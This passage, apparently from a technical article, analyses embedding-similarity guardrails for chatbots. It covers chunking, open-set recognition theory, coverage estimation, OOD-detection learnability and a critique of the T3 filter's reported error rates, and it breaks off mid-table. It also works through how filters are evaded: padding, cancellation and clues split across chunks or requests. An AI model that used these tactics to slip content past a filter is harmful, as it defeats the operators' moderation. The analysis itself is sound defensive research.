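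Overlapping chunks keep the spoiler from being split. If an 80-word chunk starts every 40 words, one chunk always contains the entire spoiler, but the filter has to embed each word about twice.

Every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If a permitted chunk has a probability p of being flagged and the n chunks are independent, the probability that the filter blocks a permitted text is

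1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% for 20 chunks and 63% for 100. To bring the rate for a 20-chunk text back to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until p is about 0.05%, which lowers coverage. Chunks of one message usually share a subject, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the true rate for 20 chunks is probably below 18%.

Chen and colleagues tested this defence on six guard models. They measured F1, which combines coverage with precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe). On texts of 32,768 words, splitting the text into 256-word chunks raised the average F1 from 40 to 78. On texts of 256 words, every chunk size they tried scored slightly lower than no chunking, at 81 to 82 instead of 83. Choosing the chunk size by text length added 22 points on average across five test collections, but it did not improve the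 score of PolyGuard, which already handled long texts well.

A guard with an F1 of 78 can still raise many false alarms. The main test collection has 17,600 unsafe and 12,800 safe texts, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73. A guard with an F1 of 78 that caught 80% of the unsafe texts would also flag about a third of the safe ones.

Chunking also fails when no single chunk expresses the forbidden content. A message might mention that the thief dropped a green glove and, three paragraphs later, that the butler is missing a green glove. The two sentences reveal the ending only when read together. Scoring the whole message as well is unlikely to help, because the two clues are a small part of it and neither resembles the stored sentence. The same problem occurs when the clues are split across separate requests.

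A filter that scores each paragraph separately can also make the opposite error and block a message that spoils nothing. For example, one paragraph may say that the butler stole the painting, and the next may explain that this is the detective's first, mistaken theory.

### Cancellation

Padding at a right angle pushes the score towards 0 but never below it. Text that points away from the stored example can do more. If the added text has a similarity of r to the example, averaging gives

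score = (a + (1 − a)r) / √(a² + (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − a)r)

Put the example at (1, 0) and the added text at (−0.5, 0.87), so that r is −0.5. When each makes up half of the message, the average is (0.25, 0.43). Its length is 0.5, and the score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.50, compared with 0.71 for padding at a right angle. All the values in this table are derived from the formula:

| Forbidden share | Added text at r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
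|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.11 | −0.41 |

The direction of the added text has little effect on the score until the forbidden part no longer dominates, and then it has a large effect. At r = −0.5, for example, the score falls to 0 when the forbidden share is one-third.

Cancellation can happen in practice only if a text's embedding behaves like the sum of its parts' embeddings and some of those parts have negative similarity to the concept.

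### Do embeddings add up from their parts?

Researchers approximated the meaning of a phrase by adding its word vectors long before current encoders existed. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) calls this a classical method and discusses its best-known defect, that a plain sum ignores word order. For example, "The maid accused the butler" and "The butler accused the maid" have the same sum.

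Adding vectors also combines ideas without removing any. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) gives the example that the vector for "king" is close to the sum of those for "royal" and "man". Addition corresponds to logical AND, while OR and NOT need different formulas. By this logic, a sentence that denies the spoiler adds a denial to the message but leaves the butler and the painting in place. This agrees with the finding that encoders place "not X" close to "X", so a sentence with the opposite meaning is unlikely to have a vector pointing in the opposite direction.

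With current encoders, the embedding of a text is still roughly the sum of the vectors for its parts. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that, with encoders from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" represents "red ball" almost as well as the phrase "red-colored ball" does. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) often rebuilt sentence embeddings from vectors for the concepts in the sentences, but this failed in some cases for every sentence encoder it compared.

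For longer texts, Lee and colleagues rebuilt each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. The sums explained 88% of the variance on average (range 75% to 99%), which corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.94 between the rebuilt and actual embeddings. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers chose the best weights for each document after seeing its embedding. Negative weights were rare and small, so a sentence almost never pushed the document's embedding away from the sentence's own direction.

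There is less evidence for encoders that embed pictures and text together. The word "not" shifts their embeddings consistently, which is one additive pattern, but this does not show that a picture of a dog beside a lamp has the average embedding of a dog picture and a lamp picture. If pictures did average in this way, padding would be more effective when matching pictures score only slightly above the threshold. For example, if a matching picture scores 0.30 against a phrase and the threshold is 0.25, filling half the picture with something unrelated would reduce the score to 0.21.

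### Are negative similarities common?

The average similarity between unrelated texts is positive in every encoder measured. Liu and Shu found averages of 0.11, 0.52 and 0.92. Gao and colleagues' sentence distances imply averages of about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large.

A positive average can still hide negative pairs, and a simple model shows how far below zero they could go. Suppose that every embedding is a mixture of one direction common to all texts and a part of its own at a right angle to it. If the average similarity is m, the common direction contributes m to every pair. The individual parts contribute at least −(1 − m), when they point in exactly opposite directions. The lowest possible similarity is then

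m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

For an average of 0.52, the minimum similarity is 0.04, so no pair could be negative. For an average of 0.92, the minimum is 0.84. Strong cancellation is possible only if the encoder has a low average. At 0.11 the minimum is −0.78, but a similarity of −0.5 would still require the individual parts to have a cosine of about −0.69, and unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are normally nearly perpendicular. Real embeddings are less regular than the model, and averages do not show how common the extreme pairs are. Cancellation at −0.5 has only been calculated, but several studies have measured the effect of padding.

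Centring, a standard way to spread out crowded scores, subtracts the average embedding from every vector. An operator who does this can make many similarities negative by accident, because the centred vectors of a collection add up to zero and their dot products therefore average slightly below zero. Centring also doesn't remove the effect of length. In Liu and Shu's test with DeBERTa, the average similarity after centring was 0.34 for comments cut to ten words, 0.03 at forty words and 0.32 at 150.

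Scoring each chunk separately helps against both padding and cancellation because text in other chunks does not affect the score of the chunk that contains the spoiler. It does not help against cancellation when the opposing words are in the same sentence as the spoiler.

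## What does open-set recognition theory guarantee?

Rewording, padding and cancellation all start with a stored example and move away from it. A forbidden text can also be unlike anything on the operator's list from the start. Open-set recognition, a branch of machine learning that developed in computer vision, studies classifiers whose inputs may come from classes absent from the training data. Its theorems cover rules that label an input by its distance from known examples, as a similarity threshold does.

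### The open-set problem

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. An ordinary classifier picks one class from a fixed set, so one trained on dogs, frogs and birds has to label a raccoon as one of those three. An open-set recogniser can also label it "unknown".

They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

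openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system should identify. If a system trains on ten classes, has to identify the same ten and never receives anything else, the openness is 0. If it receives inputs from 30 classes, the openness is 1 − √(20/40) = 0.29, and with 1,000 classes it is 0.86. A guardrail for a public chatbot has an openness close to 1, because users can write about anything.

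Linear classifiers do badly on open-set problems because they give each class a half-space, which is unbounded. In Scheirer and colleagues' illustration, a plane separates dogs from frogs and birds, and a raccoon is classified as a dog because it falls on the dogs' side, even though it is far from any dog.

### Open space risk

Open space is the part of the feature space that lies further than a chosen distance r from every training example of a class. Let S be a large ball that contains all those examples, and O the open space inside it. If f(x) is 1 wherever the recogniser assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk is

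R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the labelled volume that lies more than a distance r from every training example. With one training example on a flat surface and r = 1, a recogniser that labels the disc of radius 1 around the example has a risk of 0. One that labels the disc of radius 2 covers four times the area, so its risk is 0.75. In 20 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about a million, so the risk is about 0.999999.

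Scheirer and colleagues calculate that a half-space through the centre of the data has a risk of 1 − (r_y/r_o)ᵈ, where r_y is the radius of a ball around the data, r_o is the radius of S and d is the number of dimensions. Even in two dimensions, the risk is 0.99 if S is ten times as wide as the ball, and it approaches 1 as S grows.

The ratio measures volume, not the number of texts. Scheirer and colleagues justify this with the principle of indifference, because far from the data there is no reason to prefer one label to another. They also allow other definitions. Volume is a crude measure for a guardrail, because encoders spread texts unevenly, so a large region may contain hardly any.

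A recogniser that labels only its own training examples has no open space risk, but it cannot recognise new examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open space risk and a weighted error on the training data. Their method adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that the class occupies a slab instead of a half-space. They treat the slab's risk as zero because the fraction of a ball that the slab fills approaches zero as the ball grows. But the slab is still unbounded, and by the ratio above, nearly all of it is open space when S is large.

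### Scores that fall with distance

Bounding the labelled region requires a different kind of score, such as the compact abating probability (CAP) introduced in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*. CAP is a probability of class membership that falls, or abates, as a point moves from the known data towards open space. If it falls far enough, a threshold confines the label to the neighbourhood of the data. "Compact" is used in the topological sense, so the labelled region is closed and bounded but can still be large.

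*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extends this to weighted sums of scores. Suppose a class has several CAP scores, perhaps one for each training example, and the recogniser adds them with weights between 0 and 1. The paper proves that, for any permitted level of open space risk, including zero, some threshold on the sum keeps the risk within that level.

Each score has a cut-off above which its labelled region contains no open space. The proof sets each score to zero outside its region and adds the results. The sum is positive only where at least one score is positive, so the region it labels lies inside the union of the separate regions. A union of finitely many bounded regions is bounded, and if none contains open space, neither does the union.

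To see the threshold's effect, suppose two training examples lie at 0 and 4 on a line. Each contributes a score of e^(−distance), and open space begins at a distance of 1.

| Threshold on the sum | Labelled region | Open space risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | One stretch from −1.40 to 5.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.42 | Two short stretches, each within 1 of an example | 0 |
| 1.05 | Nothing | Undefined |

At a threshold of 0.25, the rule labels the gap between the examples because their two scores add up to enough, although neither example is close. At 1.05, the rule no longer recognises even its own training examples. Bendale and Boult warn that a recogniser at the zero-risk threshold may have little or no ability to generalise.

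They did not use that threshold in their experiments. Their recogniser, Nearest Non-Outlier, accepts an image as a member of a class if it lies within a fixed distance of the class average. They chose the distance by testing on both known and unknown classes, so it depended on which unknown classes they had. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes of photographs, Nearest Non-Outlier scored almost 74% higher than a method that always chose the class with the nearest average.

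The theorem also holds when the recogniser takes the maximum of the scores instead of their sum. A deny-list guardrail takes the maximum, so the theorem applies to it if its similarity score is a CAP.

### Rejection rules that do not qualify

A threshold does not limit open space risk if the score stays high far from the data. Bendale and Boult give the example of softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When applied to distances, softmax can give the nearest class a probability close to 1 even when every class is far away.

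Qiu and Li's harmfulness score is a softmax over the distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes, so it depends only on the difference between those distances. For example, if the same formula is applied on a line with T = 1, a harmful prototype at 0 and a benign one at 10, a point at −100 is 100 from the first and 110 from the second. Its score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995, exactly the same as the score of the harmful prototype itself. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, which rules out such extreme distances but doesn't change the score's dependence on the difference alone.

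In a supplement to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult point out that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property, because two points can lie in almost the same direction and still be far apart. A cosine threshold of 0.8, for example, labels every point in an infinitely long cone with a half-angle of 37 degrees.

The objection doesn't apply if every embedding has length 1. The cone then meets the sphere in a cap, and a similarity of at least 0.8 means a straight-line distance of at most √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But every region on a sphere is bounded, including the whole sphere, so boundedness alone doesn't restrict what a guardrail blocks. The useful guarantee is that every blocked text has an embedding within a distance of an example's that the operator chooses.

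### OpenMax

The best-known use of the theorem is OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult built for AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. AlexNet normally ends with softmax, so one of the known classes always wins. OpenMax replaces that step as follows:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors (the class scores before softmax) of the training images that the network classified correctly.
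2. Fit a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances between those images and the average.
3. For a new image, use the curves of its ten highest-scoring classes to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier from each.
4. Reduce those ten scores accordingly, and give the amount removed to an additional class, "unknown".
5. Convert the scores to probabilities, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

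If the top class has a score of 20 and the image is certain to be an outlier from it, the class keeps 2 and "unknown" receives 18. (The weighting formula printed in the paper has the opposite effect and reduces the scores of images close to the average. It is probably a slip, because the explanation around it describes the rejection of distant ones.)

A class's remaining weight falls with distance because the outlier probability rises, so the weight can serve as a compact abating probability (CAP). Bendale and Boult conclude from their earlier theorems that thresholding OpenMax's probabilities limits open space risk "as measured in the AV feature space", the space of activation vectors.

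The test set for OpenMax contained 80,000 images: 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the unmodified network.

OpenMax can still accept inputs from unknown classes that resemble known ones. For example, a photograph of an unfamiliar kind of shark can have an activation vector close to the average for a familiar kind. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the photograph isn't in open space.

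### What the theorem protects

The book club's deny list contains "The butler stole the painting." The known class is "forbidden", and the theorem limits how far that label extends. Questions about meeting times or parking lie far from the stored sentence, so the filter passes them. But "Don't trust the man who brings the tea in chapter one" gives away the same ending and may also lie far enough from the stored sentence to pass.

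If the club uses an allow list, it stores examples of permitted questions instead of forbidden ones, and the filter can permit only questions close to those examples. The filter blocks the hint about the tea, but it also blocks an innocent question on a subject that nobody thought to include.

| Text | Deny list | Allow list |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, close to a stored example | Blocks | Passes (error) |
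| Forbidden, far from every stored example | Passes (error) | Blocks |
| Permitted, close to a stored example | Blocks (error) | Passes |
| Permitted, far from every stored example | Passes | Blocks (error) |

The theorem concerns only the two rows for distant texts. For a deny list, it protects exclusion only for permitted texts unlike any forbidden example. It does not protect coverage, and a stricter threshold lowers the open space risk but lets more forbidden text through. For an allow list, it keeps unfamiliar text from passing, even if nobody anticipated that text. For either kind of list, it does not protect against errors close to an example, such as confusing a request to forge a doctor's note with a request to spot a forged one.

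The difference between the lists comes from how the filter handles unknown inputs. In Bendale and Boult's scheme, the system labels an unfamiliar input "unknown", a person identifies it, and the system adds the new class. A deny-list guardrail has no "unknown" label and permits everything unfamiliar.

### Different texts with the same embedding

Open space risk depends on distances between embeddings, so the encoder's quality limits the guarantee. If two texts have the same embedding, the guardrail blocks both or allows both, however different they are.

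Such pairs must exist. An embedding of 1,536 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 49,152 bits, so there are at most 2^49,152 possible embeddings. With 95 printable characters, there are about 2^52,559 strings of 8,000 characters. If an encoder gives each string one embedding, some strings must have the same embedding. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the same argument applies to meaningful texts if they are long enough. A simpler case is two documents that differ only beyond the encoder's length limit.

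An allow list passes a forbidden text if its embedding is close enough to a permitted example to fall inside that example's cap. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the embedding is not in open space. OpenMax has the same weakness with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to change the network's answer. Bendale and Boult expect it to reject a hammerhead shark altered to register as a scuba diver, since the two classes produce very different activation vectors, but to miss one altered to register as a great white shark.

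A second theorem in Bendale and Boult's earlier paper extends a limit on open space risk from transformed features to the original ones. It covers only linear transformations, and text encoders are far from linear. Even in the linear case, any risk that remains may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the transformation discards.

### How many caps would cover a concept?

The theorem holds for a list of any length and does not show how many examples a concept needs. A calculation with idealised geometry shows how quickly the number can grow. On a sphere in d dimensions, a cap with an angular radius θ of less than 90 degrees covers at most

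½ (sin θ)^(d−1)

of the surface. At a threshold of 0.8, cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6. In 20 dimensions, a cap therefore covers at most ½ × 0.6¹⁹, or about 0.00003 of the sphere, and covering all of it takes at least 33,000 caps. Here is the same lower bound for other cases:

| Dimensions | Caps needed at threshold 0.8 | Caps needed at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 199 | 15 |
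| 20 | 33,000 | 139 |
| 50 | 148 billion | 112,000 |

The true numbers are higher. Using the exact area of a cap in 20 dimensions raises the minimum at a threshold of 0.8 to about 149,000, and the caps must overlap to cover the sphere, which raises the number further.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real concept. Forbidden texts fill only part of the sphere, and if they occupied a thousandth of the 20-dimensional one, 33 examples would be needed instead of 33,000. The number of coordinates in an embedding also matters less than the number of independent ways forbidden texts vary, which nobody knows for a concept such as fraud. The table does show that each additional kind of variation multiplies the number of examples needed.

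### Estimating what a list misses

If an operator's list of examples is a random sample from some source, the operator can estimate how much of that source the list covers without knowing the source's distribution. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) traces the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Suppose a traveller has seen six zebras, three elephants and one lion. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal is a new species is the share of sightings whose species has appeared only once. Only the lion qualifies, so the estimate is 1 in 10.

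Almost every text is unique, so counting exact repeats would be useless for a guardrail. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the method to distances. The estimate becomes the share of examples with no other example within the threshold.

Suppose an operator collects 10,000 forbidden prompts at random from one source, and 1,200 of them have no neighbour within the threshold. About 12% of new forbidden prompts from that source will then fall outside every cap, so the list covers about 88%. Maurer proves that the root-mean-square error of this estimate is at most √(7/n), or 2.6 percentage points for n = 10,000. A guarantee at 95% confidence is much looser and puts the uncovered share between 4% and 20%. A separate random test set of 1,000 prompts would narrow the uncertainty to about two points either way, so it is better to use one if it is available.

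For an allow list, the same calculation gives the false alarm rate. If 1,200 of 10,000 permitted examples have no neighbour, the filter will wrongly block about 12% of new permitted requests from the same source.

The method requires independent random examples, so a list written by hand doesn't qualify. Removing near-duplicates also makes the estimate invalid. If the operator deletes every example that has a neighbour within the threshold, all the remaining examples are isolated and the estimate is 100%, whatever the real coverage.

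Maurer also shows that a single example can determine how much a list covers. Suppose most of a source's points lie on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, roughly 1.41 apart, with a few at the centre. A filter that matches points within a distance of 1.2 will miss nearly everything new unless its list includes the centre. With the centre on the list it misses nothing, because every point on the sphere is at distance 1 from the centre.

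Something similar could happen with real encoders. With BGE, pairs of random comments had an average similarity of 0.52. If this similarity comes from a direction that all the comments share, a text whose embedding points exactly along that direction would have a similarity of about √0.52 ≈ 0.72 to each of them. At a threshold of 0.6, the comments would lie outside one another's caps but inside this text's cap. Adding the text would greatly increase coverage but also block ordinary comments.

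For any fixed source, the missing share eventually falls to zero as the sample grows, under mild mathematical conditions. This supports the claim that a long enough list can bound a source. The 12% figure does not apply to someone who chooses inputs deliberately, because that person can look for prompts in the uncovered part. Even someone who drew ten prompts at random from the original source would have a 72% chance of getting at least one past the filter, since 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 0.72.

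Maurer discusses the case where every permitted text is more than a distance γ from every forbidden one. An allow-list filter with radius γ then never passes a forbidden text, and its false alarms fall towards zero as the number of permitted examples grows. But γ has to be smaller than the smallest gap between the two groups, which is narrow for slightly edited prompts like those of Kim and colleagues, and zero when a nurse and a poisoner ask the same question in the same words.

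### Can a system learn to detect the unfamiliar?

An allow list is a simple form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which a system learns from one source of data and has to recognise inputs from any other. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this. They require that, as the algorithm sees more examples, its expected error approaches the lowest error that any rule in its family can achieve, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of sources considered.

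Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a rule h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error rate on foreign ones, and α the share of foreign inputs. The overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

The algorithm has no foreign examples and does not know α, so neither can influence which rule it picks. For any rule it picks, the error is a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1. Matching the lowest achievable error at every α is therefore possible only if that error is also a straight line:

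min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition and prove that learning is impossible without it. Overlap between permitted and forbidden texts can break it. Suppose 20% of each fall in a shared region of embedding space and have the same distribution there, while the rest are cleanly separated. A rule that passes the shared region has an error of 0.2α, and one that blocks it has 0.2(1 − α). The lower of the two rises to 0.1 at α = 0.5 and then falls, so it is not a straight line. The right-hand side of the condition is 0 for every α, because passing everything makes no errors on permitted texts and blocking everything makes none on forbidden ones.

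More permitted examples do not help, because they carry no information about α. An operator who knows that forbidden requests are rare can let through texts in the shared region, but the filter then misses 20% of forbidden texts. Since overlap is always possible, Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn OOD detection for every pair of sources, unless its rules are trivial.

Removing the overlap isn't enough. A learner that has seen 1,000 permitted texts cannot tell whether an empty patch between them belongs to permitted texts that have not turned up yet or to forbidden ones, because both cases produce the same training data. Fang and colleagues prove that learning remains impossible without overlap under three conditions:

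- The family of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.
- For every point, at least one rule in the family rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many points a rule can accept.

A finite VC dimension usually makes ordinary classification learnable, so the problem is much harder without out-of-distribution examples. An allow list with a fixed maximum number of caps meets all three conditions, but the theorem doesn't apply to a list that stores every example it receives, because that list has no fixed maximum. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to a weaker, non-uniform definition of learning, under which OOD detection is still not always learnable when the sources do not overlap.

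In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, a ranking measure, so better threshold tuning can't remove the difficulty.

Learning is possible in more restricted settings. For rules built from standard fully connected neural networks, and with no overlap, Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection is learnable exactly when the feature space contains finitely many points. Embeddings on a computer meet this condition because their precision is limited, but this is little help in practice because there can be so many possible embeddings. If N embeddings are equally likely, Berend and Kontorovich's formula gives an expected unseen share of (1 − 1/N)ⁿ after n examples. After N examples, the learner still hasn't seen about 37% of them, and N could be as large as 2^49,152.

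A more useful case has a finite number of possible familiar sources. Learning is then possible if and only if, for each familiar source, a single rule can come as close as required to the lowest error both on that source and on every foreign source that might accompany it. The learner doesn't need to know the foreign sources.

Fang and colleagues also consider sources that together fill a known region fairly evenly. A large patch of that region without permitted examples must then be foreign, which gives the learner the information it otherwise lacks. To apply this to text, an operator would have to know in advance which parts of embedding space people's writing can reach.

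All these results apply to a learner with examples from only one side. A deny list reverses the roles, so the forbidden text is familiar and everything permitted is foreign. An operator with labelled examples of both kinds has an ordinary classification problem, at least for the sources the examples came from, and the impossibility theorems do not apply to it. Detection can also succeed for particular pairs of sources without contradicting the theorems. Fang and colleagues expect OOD detection to work for images when the foreign ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. For a chatbot that answers tax questions, a request for a soup recipe is a comparable case. A request for help hiding income from the tax office is much harder to detect, because it shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with the questions the chatbot should answer.

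## Does it work better to bound what is allowed?

An allow-list guardrail blocks whatever is unlike its permitted examples, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every forbidden text. The learnability theorems show that no detector of unfamiliar inputs can work for every pair of sources, but one could still work on the texts people actually send. Researchers have tested such detectors for years, mostly on images and more recently on prompts to language models.

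### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A detector can use a generative model to reject unfamiliar inputs. After training on familiar data, the model can assign any input a likelihood, which is the density of the model's probability distribution at that point, and the detector rejects inputs with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail badly. They trained an image generator called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of pictures of house numbers.

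They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. On average, the model gave a far higher likelihood to house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to the kind of picture it was trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same fault, and a model trained on pictures of clothing gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher likelihood to the photographs.

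One explanation is that the most likely inputs are not the typical ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, with a 60% chance of heads each time. The most likely single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But nearly every run has close to 600 heads, because there are far more such sequences, known as the typical set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) describes the same effect in generative models with many dimensions, where familiar images lie away from the point of highest density. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would accept the run of 1,000 heads, while a typicality test would reject it because its likelihood is too high.

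*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the models never generate the unfamiliar images they assign such high likelihoods. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they occupy a very thin region of the space of possible images. Their high likelihood is a high probability density, but the region has so little volume that the total probability of generating an image from it is almost zero.

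Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that earlier researchers derived. If P is the familiar source, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model, then

average log-likelihood on P − average log-likelihood on Q = D(Q‖p) − D(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D measures how badly the model fits a source, and H is the source's entropy, roughly how varied its images are. Suppose D(P‖p) is 0, meaning the model fits the familiar images perfectly, and D(Q‖p) is 100 bits for the unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar images have 300 bits less entropy, the difference is −200 bits, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood even though it fits them worse.

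Kim and Yoon's remedy adds noise to each image before the model scores it. An image gets more noise the lower its cosine similarity to its nearest match in a store of familiar images. This put the likelihoods in the expected order for ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when the model received the noise without the image. The information about content must therefore have come from the similarity score, which works like an allow-list. The generative model's likelihoods mostly reflected the amount of noise.

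Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Resultant* (2024), for example, points out that image complexity cannot explain the failures that occur when the datasets are similarly complex.

### Which question does a detector answer?

Many other detectors use a classifier trained on familiar data. Some measure how far an input's features (the classifier's internal activations) lie from those of the training data, and others check how confident the classifier is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different source.

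In one demonstration, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features. Feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence also failed in a test with text. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs. At that threshold, the model also accepted more than 90% of the pairs from two other collections.

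They also measured how much a better scoring rule could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this because it has no unfamiliar examples. Even with features from a very large image model, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test set. Feature distance did worse, largely because it gave weight to irrelevant directions. Keeping only the useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

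An allow-list guardrail also relies on feature distance. The confusion between cats and dogs may be less of a problem for it, because a text encoder learns from far more varied data than three classes of images. Irrelevant directions are just as much of a problem, because a cosine score has fixed weights.

Likelihood has a related flaw. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally unusual among familiar values. But if familiar and unfamiliar values are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. Knowing how unusual a text is among permitted texts is therefore not enough to tell whether it is forbidden.

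### Near and far

Researchers call an unfamiliar input far OOD if it is very different from the familiar data and near OOD if it is similar. They also distinguish a semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a new class, from a covariate shift, in which the form changes but the right answer stays the same, as when a photograph of a cat becomes a cartoon of one.

Suppose the book club's allow-list contains the question "Who is the butler?" The question "Who is the thief?" differs by one word but asks for the ending, so it is near OOD. "Is there parking for a horse?" is far OOD but doesn't ask about the plot. A permitted question in another language is a covariate shift, and the guardrail should pass it even though it may share no words with the examples. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity can pass the question about the thief and block the other two.

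A harmful request written like an ordinary one is the hard case for the same reason, since only its purpose is different.

### How T3 works

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for bounding what is allowed. It argues that a list of known harms will always lag behind attackers, whereas ordinary requests occupy a fairly concentrated region of embedding space that attacks have to leave. This is plausible for attacks that use elaborate role play or strange strings of characters, but less so for a harmful question asked plainly.

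Their filter, T3, learns only from prompts labelled safe:

1. The researchers collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations.
2. Three encoders embed each prompt.
3. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics that describe how a text lies among its neighbours.
4. A density model learns which combinations of the resulting twelve numbers are normal for safe prompts. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture and another a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of its examples.
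5. T3 flags a new text if its twelve numbers are unusual.

Two of T3's four statistics use balls around the stored prompts, each extending to the prompt's k-th nearest stored neighbour. The first is whether the new text falls inside any ball, and the second is how many balls contain it. Used alone, the first would be an allow-list whose balls are small where stored prompts are dense and large where they are sparse.

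The other two use a ball around the new text that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test. T3 records what share of the stored prompts is inside this ball and whether any are.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that these statistics can distinguish two sources under certain conditions. Suppose the numbers of stored and tested texts are equal and large, and k is 5. If both groups come from the same source, the chance that a tested text's ball contains a stored prompt is

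1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.993

Now suppose the tested texts come from a harmful source. Half of them lie where safe prompts are only 0.1 times as dense as harmful ones, and half where safe prompts are 1.9 times as dense. The chance falls to

1 − ½(e^(−0.5) + e^(−9.5)) ≈ 0.70

The proof concerns averages over many texts from one source. It can show that two collections differ, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict on any single text.

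### What the reported error rates mean

The paper defines FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but its figures do not fit that definition. On OR-Bench, a test with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, one version of T3 has an FPR@95 of 0.2217, which matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. On the same test, several weak methods have an F1 score of exactly 0.8333, the score a filter would get by passing every prompt if safe prompts counted as the positive class.

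The figures instead fit Li and colleagues' convention, in which the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and the error rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through. On this reading, the headline result of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, means that T3 missed 2% of the tweets while blocking 5% of safe prompts. These figures cannot support the paper's claim of far fewer needless refusals than rival filters, because every threshold in the comparison blocks about the same share of safe prompts.

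### Results on hate speech and harmful requests

The table shows the share of harmful texts each method missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of safe prompts. The ranges for T3 cover its two versions. The older methods are nine OOD detectors, mostly designed for images, that Ganguly and colleagues adapted to text embeddings.

| Test set | T3 | Nine older OOD methods | Distance to nearest safe prompts |
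|---|---|---|---|
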